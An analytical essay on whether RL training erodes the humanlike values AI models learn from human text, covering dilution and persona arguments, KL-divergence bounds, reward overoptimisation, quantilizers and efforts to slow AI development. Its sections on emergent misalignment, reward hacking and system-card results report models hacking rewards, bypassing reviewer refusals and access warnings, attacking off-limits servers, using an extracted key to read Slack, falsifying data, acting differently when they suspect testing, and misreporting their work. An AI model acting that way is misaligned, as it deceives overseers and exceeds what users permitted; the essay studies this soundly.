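Byrnes's dilution argument is about a model that keeps learning from its own discoveries, as in his sealed box. Once those discoveries make up nearly everything the model has learned, he expects little of the niceness from pretraining to remain.

RL's share of computation is a poor measure of this dilution. A right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit of information about an attempt, even one 10,000 tokens long, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Byrnes says that only a model in which RL had made pretraining irrelevant would test his claim.

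One commenter suggested alternating capability training with character training. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each round of capability training moves the character one unit further from where the developer wants it, and each round of character training then removes a fifth of the gap. The gap settles at four units. If character training removes only a twentieth, the gap settles at 19.

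Byrnes expects the correction from character training to weaken as the model learns, because it relies on associations from human text, such as the one between promising honesty and being honest. If everyone on the internet who promised honesty then lied, training a model to say "I will be honest" would make it lie. A gentle correction, like RLHF with a KL penalty, would eventually be too weak to pull the model back, and a strong one would reward the model for fooling its judge.

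The thought experiment shows that "honest" gets its meaning from training text, but not that later training would change that meaning. Learning to prove theorems doesn't teach a model to lie after promising honesty. Training that rewarded such lies would, but then the reward would be at fault. The associations learned from human text might also decay if a model went long enough without it. RL has so far changed few token predictions and caused less forgetting than fine-tuning, which suggests that any decay is slow. But those runs were tiny compared with centuries of learning.

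### Growing up with no example to follow

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock grants that post-training can give a model a decent, humanlike character, and asks what would happen if RL then made the model superintelligent. This argument doesn't depend on centuries of learning.

A model's character can affect which actions it proposes and which of them it chooses. If a baby is sitting between a robot and the coffee machine, a model with a kind character won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. Human text offers plenty of guidance about babies, but a superintelligence would consider many options that human text gives no guidance on, so the model would have to extrapolate. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous character would think of "plorking humanity's greenge".

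People who became far more intelligent would have to extrapolate too, but Bostock thinks they would do it differently. On this admittedly incomplete account, a brain models both how the world is and how it would like the world to be, and revises the two together as it gains experience. RL on checkable problems is more like growing up by doing endless programming and maths problems, with heroin as the reward and electric shocks as the punishment, which nobody would choose. Bostock thinks the two processes would probably lead to different values, just as an arrow shot at a wall in the dark would probably miss the paint from someone else's paintball.

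The comparison leaves out that the model starts with a character that already resembles a person's, so how far the two diverge depends on how each develops from there. Bostock's essay also sets a narrower target than premise 4 does. It requires the same mixture of values that people would reach by growing wiser in ways they endorse, and it treats a near miss as fatal. A model could miss that target and still be kind, honest and recognisably humanlike.

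One commenter replied that people who enhanced themselves would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy. Embryo selection seems fairly safe but could raise intelligence only by a limited amount. Direct changes to the brain might go further, but they could distort people's values much as RL might distort a model's. This is a good objection to using human growth as a safe standard, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

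Another commenter argued that if developers alternate character and capability training all the way up to superintelligence, the model would never suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence would behave. The traits that training has strengthened should mostly persist. On this view, the danger is that existing flaws persist too, such as a habit of displaying virtue without caring about it, which might show only once the model had power.

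A third suggestion was to stop at human-level AI safety researchers, since the training data can supply characters of that kind, and let them work out how to align their successors. Bostock doubts that they would be free to object, because developers would retrain a model that refused to work. Bostock thinks the drive most likely to survive in future Claude models is the one to write code for Anthropic. A commenter replied that current models seem to treat short-term rewards as separate from long-term aims, and that one could probably train an excellent programmer to pursue many different visions of the future without making it worse at programming. Nobody in the thread reported an experiment on either claim.

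### What a limit on distance can guarantee

Perhaps a superintelligent model would just be an ordinary model with extraordinary luck, one that always tried the right idea first. A commenter who suggested this argued that RL can't then push the model further towards danger than it moves the model overall. This is right, and it gives a precise form to part of premise 4. Suppose the starting model does something terrible with probability $p$ and the trained model does it with probability $q$. Sorting all responses into terrible and harmless can't increase the KL divergence between the two models, so

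$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{trained}}\parallel\pi_{\text{start}})$$

If the starting model does the terrible thing once in a billion responses, the trained model can do it at most this often:

| KL divergence over a whole response | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 6% |
| 5 nats | 27% |
| 20.7 nats or more | 100% |

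Staying very close to a decent model therefore guarantees fairly decent behaviour, but only up to a divergence of 20.7 nats. A reasoning model can easily move 65 nats through changes in wording and length alone. Above 20.7 nats, a developer can learn almost nothing from the divergence about whether the model's values are good or bad.

### How cheating can change a character

Staying close to human data doesn't guarantee that a model will behave decently, because those data include liars and murderers. The persona selection model is the theory that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters a model learned to simulate. It predicts that a small amount of training can bring out one of the bad ones. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of rewarding a response by asking what sort of character would have given it.

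Their main evidence is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model that learned to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states. Both changes fit the kind of person likely to have written the training data. People who slip security holes into a customer's code are more likely to be malicious, and people who use those bird names are more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

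Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. In GPT-4o, researchers found the pattern of activity that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and strengthening or weakening it changed how badly the model behaved. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text, so the training had moved the model towards a kind of person already described in that text.

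Changing the training examples so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code can keep the model from becoming broadly malicious, though it still learns to write the same code. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for real bullying.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to commercial practice. During RL of the kind the company uses in production, a model learned to hack its rewards, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Learning to cheat led the model to misbehave in other ways. Reframing the cheating during training so that it no longer implied a bad character reduced this wider misbehaviour.

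A defender of premise 4 could point out that the reframing also reduces distance. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a model writes insecure code in answer to 1 per cent of ordinary requests and 50 per cent of requests that ask for it. Training it to do so every time moves it at least 4.6 nats in the first case and only 0.7 in the second. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of what the training implied from the effect of how far it moved the model. But a model that learns to open every response with "Alright", after doing so 1 per cent of the time, also moves 4.6 nats, and nobody would expect it to become malicious, so what the behaviour implies about the speaker must matter a good deal.

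These results are strong evidence that flawed rewards can damage a model's character, but they provide little evidence about what extensive RL with sound rewards would do. The possibility that sound rewards would avoid this damage is of limited reassurance in practice, because models optimised hard against a learned reward model tend to find its flaws. Byrnes would add that a capable enough system will find flaws in any reward that people know how to write.

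### Where a humanlike character might stop being enough

Moving away from the base model can also improve a model's behaviour. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's words rather than answer as the assistant. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had moved Claude away from the statistics of human text by making it favour the harmless task.

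The result also complicates the persona selection model, because the preference appeared outside the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations, including that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences. The latter is called the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster, and holds that an alien agent is wearing the character as a mask. They think the existing evidence does little to settle which explanation is right.

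They also describe a subtler possibility, in which a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that the user likes. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though no single character did, so examining each character's motives would not reveal this tendency.

Most features of these networks seem to survive post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which less than 1 per cent of the internal features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. Another found a direction in the network's activity that separates the helpful assistant from other characters, and the same direction was already in the base models. When training rewards things a helpful, knowledgeable person might do, reusing a character is an easy way to satisfy it. This might no longer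 be easy if developers trained models to read industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories directly.

This suggests a more useful version of premise 4, in which training puts a humanlike character at risk when it rewards behaviour that no such character could plausibly produce. A superhumanly reliable proof in ordinary mathematics is compatible with a humanlike character, because a very careful mathematician might write it. Fraud that earns a high score is also compatible with one, but that character would be a fraudster's.

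Developers can partly supply the missing examples that worry Bostock. Tice and colleagues (2026), whom Marks and colleagues cite, added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data, and the finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. Marks and colleagues want more stories about AIs with traits that people have no reason to develop, such as comfort with being switched off. But human authors can describe a good superintelligence only as far as they can imagine one.

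### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

If values had to fade as capability rose, each new model should behave worse than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite for its flagship. The company compared Astra with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without most of the safeguards that surround the released products:

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
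|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

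OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra's training had finished, so the improvement there can't come from practising on them. The hacking test is less independent. OpenAI designed it after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Astra's training didn't include copies of the test, but it did penalise cheating on other tasks.

The last row may be the most informative, because it comes from 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI had both models continue each task with simulated tools. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.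 OpenAI mostly blames such behaviour on overeagerness and a habit of treating everything not clearly forbidden as allowed, both of which are common in people.

Some outside results were also encouraging. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave the models a simulated research task about AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

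But Astra may behave well partly because it suspects it is being tested. In half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In the Codex simulation, such mentions appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of Sol's. Astra still drew about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI left those tasks out, but this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

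The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got worse results when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs it invented identities and made honest contributions to win the developers' trust. It tried to ask the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

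None of this evidence isolates the effect of distance from human data. OpenAI says its alignment changes for Astra ranged from the mix of pretraining data to RL grading, and outsiders can't measure how far either model is from its base model. The comparison shows that a more capable model can do better on many tests of restraint and honesty when its developer trains for them. This is evidence against the claim that capability necessarily erodes such behaviour, though it may still do so without such training.

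### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI cancelled the October release.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. An obstacle may be a bug the user wants fixed or a restriction the user wants respected, and training that rewards persistence has to teach the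 model to tell them apart. Human contractors paid only on completion face a similar temptation to ignore restrictions.

Recent models have become more capable with each release, but their behaviour has both improved and worsened. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 in most of OpenAI's tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse again. A steady loss of humanlike values with distance from human data would not produce this pattern, but changes in what each round of training rewarded easily could.

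OpenAI's response suggests it blames the later training more than the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception, and use RL to reward the correct behaviour. The dilution argument will look weaker if better rewards fix the problem and the fix lasts through much more RL. But if each fix works only until the next large increase in training, Byrnes's prediction that character training loses its effect will look much stronger.

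## What staying close to human data costs developers

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, even though it was also better at finishing complex tasks. According to premise 5, competition will make such decisions rare. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, time or computing power that a developer gives up for safety. The smaller this tax is, the weaker premise 5 becomes, because a company has less reason to drop the safety measure.

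How much capability a developer gives up by keeping a model near human data depends on how the best achievable capability changes with distance from the base model. If it levels off early, staying close sacrifices little. If it keeps rising, developers who let their models move further get better products, and competitors have to follow or lose customers. The shape of this curve depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

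### When the reward is a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored their outputs.

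The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under RL follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain. The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone once $d$ is $e$ times larger, which is about 7.4 times as many nats. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, quality peaks at 20 nats, and at 148 nats the model is no better than when it started.

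A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold score peaked higher when the proxy had more parameters or was trained on more data. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

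Those experiments left open how far a given amount of preference data can safely take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. With $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, the second term is 13.3 nats. Moving the model further than that can't raise the limit, and ten times as much data would extend the useful distance by only 2.3 nats. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely. The proof treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve, so it leaves out much of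 what a real reward model learns by generalising.

For work that people have to judge, a developer who stays fairly close to human data gives up little, since going too far makes the product worse by the developer's own standard. But a limit that sacrifices little quality isn't necessarily safe. At 13.3 nats, something the starting model does once in a billion responses could still become something it does two thirds of the time.

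### When the reward is exact

A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because any proof it accepts is valid. The curve then keeps rising until the distance reaches $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the base model's success rate, so the less often the base model solves a problem, the later the curve flattens. A limit of 3 nats per response wouldn't restrict the success rate on a problem that the base model solves one time in four, but it would hold the rate to about 26 per cent on a problem that the base model solves one time in a million.

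This helps explain why developers dropped the KL penalty from many recipes for reasoning models while keeping it in most RLHF. They have also loosened the cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability. *Sparse but Critical* compares caps of 0.2 and 0.28 in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the looser cap, training spread its changes over more tokens and more often overrode predictions the base model had been confident about.

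Whether competitors will keep pushing depends on how long RL continues to pay. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the score before RL, $C$ is the computation spent, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. The early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the rest well. Different recipes had different ceilings, so a company that reaches one ceiling can look for a recipe with a higher one.

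*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late, beyond the reach of most training runs. The alternative is a law in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount. The two laws can be nearly impossible to tell apart at first. Suppose $B$ is 1 and a developer fits a straight line through the first two points:

| Computation, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of the final gain, S-curve | Prediction of the straight line |
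|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 94% | 117% |

Both laws fitted real runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation already used, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. A developer often can't know whether the next few doublings of computation will bring a large gain or almost nothing, and a company that fears its rivals will probably pay to find out. But these curves plot gains against computation, so they don't show how far the extra training takes a model from human text.

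### Choosing among the best human-like actions

Instead of limiting average distance, a developer could limit how much more likely each individual action becomes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes such a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the highest-ranked actions, for example the top 1 per cent.

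The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability that a person would take action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm the action does, which is never negative. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction $q$ gives each action a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $\gamma(a)/q$, because it drops everything below the cut-off and scales up the rest. Therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

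A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent of human actions multiplies expected harm by at most 100, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. If people would do something disastrous once in a billion actions, the quantilizer does it at most once in ten million. Its KL divergence from the human distribution is 4.6 nats, but a system constrained only by a KL limit of 5 nats could do the same disastrous thing up to 27 per cent of the time.

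The price is a cap on capability. If the quality of human actions follows a bell curve, a quantilizer does this well:

| Slice it chooses from | Largest possible increase in expected harm | Average quality, in standard deviations above the human mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 times | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.4 |
| Top millionth | 1,000,000 times | 4.9 |

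Moving from the top 1 per cent to the top millionth permits 10,000 times as much harm but less than doubles the quality. This trade-off suits a developer who wants very good human work better than one who wants a plan no human would think of.

Best-of-100 sampling from a base model gives the same bound on harmful responses as a quantilizer. A harmful response can be chosen only if it is among the 100 samples, so it is at most 100 times as likely as in a single draw. This also avoids having to train a quantilizer, which a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called an open problem. But each answer takes about 100 times as much compute.

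The bound weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that takes ten steps, each from the top 1 per cent of what people would do, can make a particular sequence $100^{10}$ times as likely as it is among people. To keep the factor at 100, the agent would have to choose once among complete plans that people might follow, which becomes less practical as tasks get longer.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also fails if an action can be better than its score suggests by an unlimited amount. In practice, developers usually know only that people's behaviour is acceptable on average. Hidden good deeds may be offsetting hidden harms, and the top-scoring slice could contain the harms without the good deeds.

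Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple simulations with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained by RL leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the RL agents in all three simulations, but they beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, where one that imitated the top 1 per cent of demonstrations clearly won. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The networks were tiny, but the results suggest that a developer might accept a cap on capability and get no improvement over copying people.

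### Building superhuman work from human-sized steps

Paul Christiano's proposal, amplification, is meant to remove the cap by combining many ordinary steps. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*. A person splits a task that is too hard for her into parts, gives each part to an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the assistant on the combined answers, and the next round begins with this better assistant.

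If amplification splits every task into ten parts, an answer after six rounds can represent a million human-sized pieces of work. The hope is that the result will be superhuman even though a person could do and check each piece. People can check the pieces because they judge a partial solution more reliably than a complete one. AlphaGo Zero's network improved similarly by learning to imitate its own search, but in amplification a person directs the search.

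Errors compound here, as in any long task. Even if each piece is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a task made of 1,000 pieces comes out right only 37 per cent of the time. Checking each piece before combining them would help, but it would take more computation and human time.

The more serious doubt is whether hard problems can be split into parts. A tax return can, but the invention of linear algebra may not be divisible if Byrnes is right about his series of one-hour workers. Any finished proof can be divided into small steps that a person could check, which may make amplification look more promising than it is. But to divide the work beforehand, the person has to know which parts the solution will need, and for an unsolved problem that may be most of the difficulty. In the experiment with fictional facts, writing the intermediate answer helped a great deal, but the right way to split those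 questions was obvious.

If amplification works only on problems that someone can already outline, it could supply much of the careful, fast and cheap work that customers want. Only companies that want new sciences would then lose much by staying close to human data.

### When human data adds capability

Premise 5 assumes a trade-off between closeness to human data and capability, but developers sometimes get both. In Diplomacy, a program weakly anchored to human play scored higher than one with no anchor. Pretraining also makes RL more efficient. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cites a result from Khatri and colleagues in which a much larger model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation. That comparison leaves out the computation used to pretrain the larger model. Still, developers may find that improving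 text prediction is the cheaper way to raise scores.

OpenAI has proposed measuring capability this way. In an essay of 30 November 2026, the company called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to base these limits on a set of tests that includes perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so a model with lower perplexity predicts text better. If the text is human, a model closer to human data counts as more intelligent by this measure, the reverse of what premise 3 would suggest.

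In the primes example, the base model that gives 77 a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 1.8 on people's answers. After RL has made it right nine times in ten, its perplexity on the same answers is 5.8, so by that measure it would count as less intelligent. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity is therefore a better measure of what models learn by imitation than of what they learn from results.

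Human data can make the tax negative early on, when a model has much to learn from people. This doesn't show whether the tax stays low at the end of a very long RL run, which is the case that matters for premise 5.

### What coordination could change

Keeping a model close to human data does a developer less commercial damage if its competitors do the same. If doing so delays the model by six weeks, a company with a three-month lead stays ahead, but a company with a two-week lead loses it unless its rivals also wait.

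In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI said democratic governments should set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed three steps in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

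Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, but the two governments that matter most, the US and China, did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins with AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a historical reason for doubt. Scientists agreed to restrain DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar conference, but commercial rivals seldom hold back, and pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max.

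Some companies have nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and related work, although smaller research runs continue.

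This is evidence against the strictest reading of premise 5, in which developers take every available gain, but the delays are short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Caution may also attract investors, which would partly offset what developers lose by delaying. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and one analyst had told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for its credibility on safety.

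Amodei now wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. OpenAI's essay instead relies on standards agreed among developers, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) says are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Diario TI points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a compulsory temporary pause, which would be simpler to enforce. During the pause, companies might have to spend all their computing power on running existing models.

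The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that Amodei's plan gives too much power to regulators whom nobody has "aligned", and would let the leading companies write the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries more that the rules would be too weak. He says outside evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and that a company could game the required risk reports.

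Neither Amodei's proposal nor OpenAI's limits how far a model may move from human data. A compulsory wait would help developers who only need extra time, since a company could spend the 60 days on its model's character without falling behind. It would not help a developer whose model stays less capable than its rivals however long the developer works on it. Fixing that would require every company to accept the same limit on capability, and a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss a rival that got ahead through RL.
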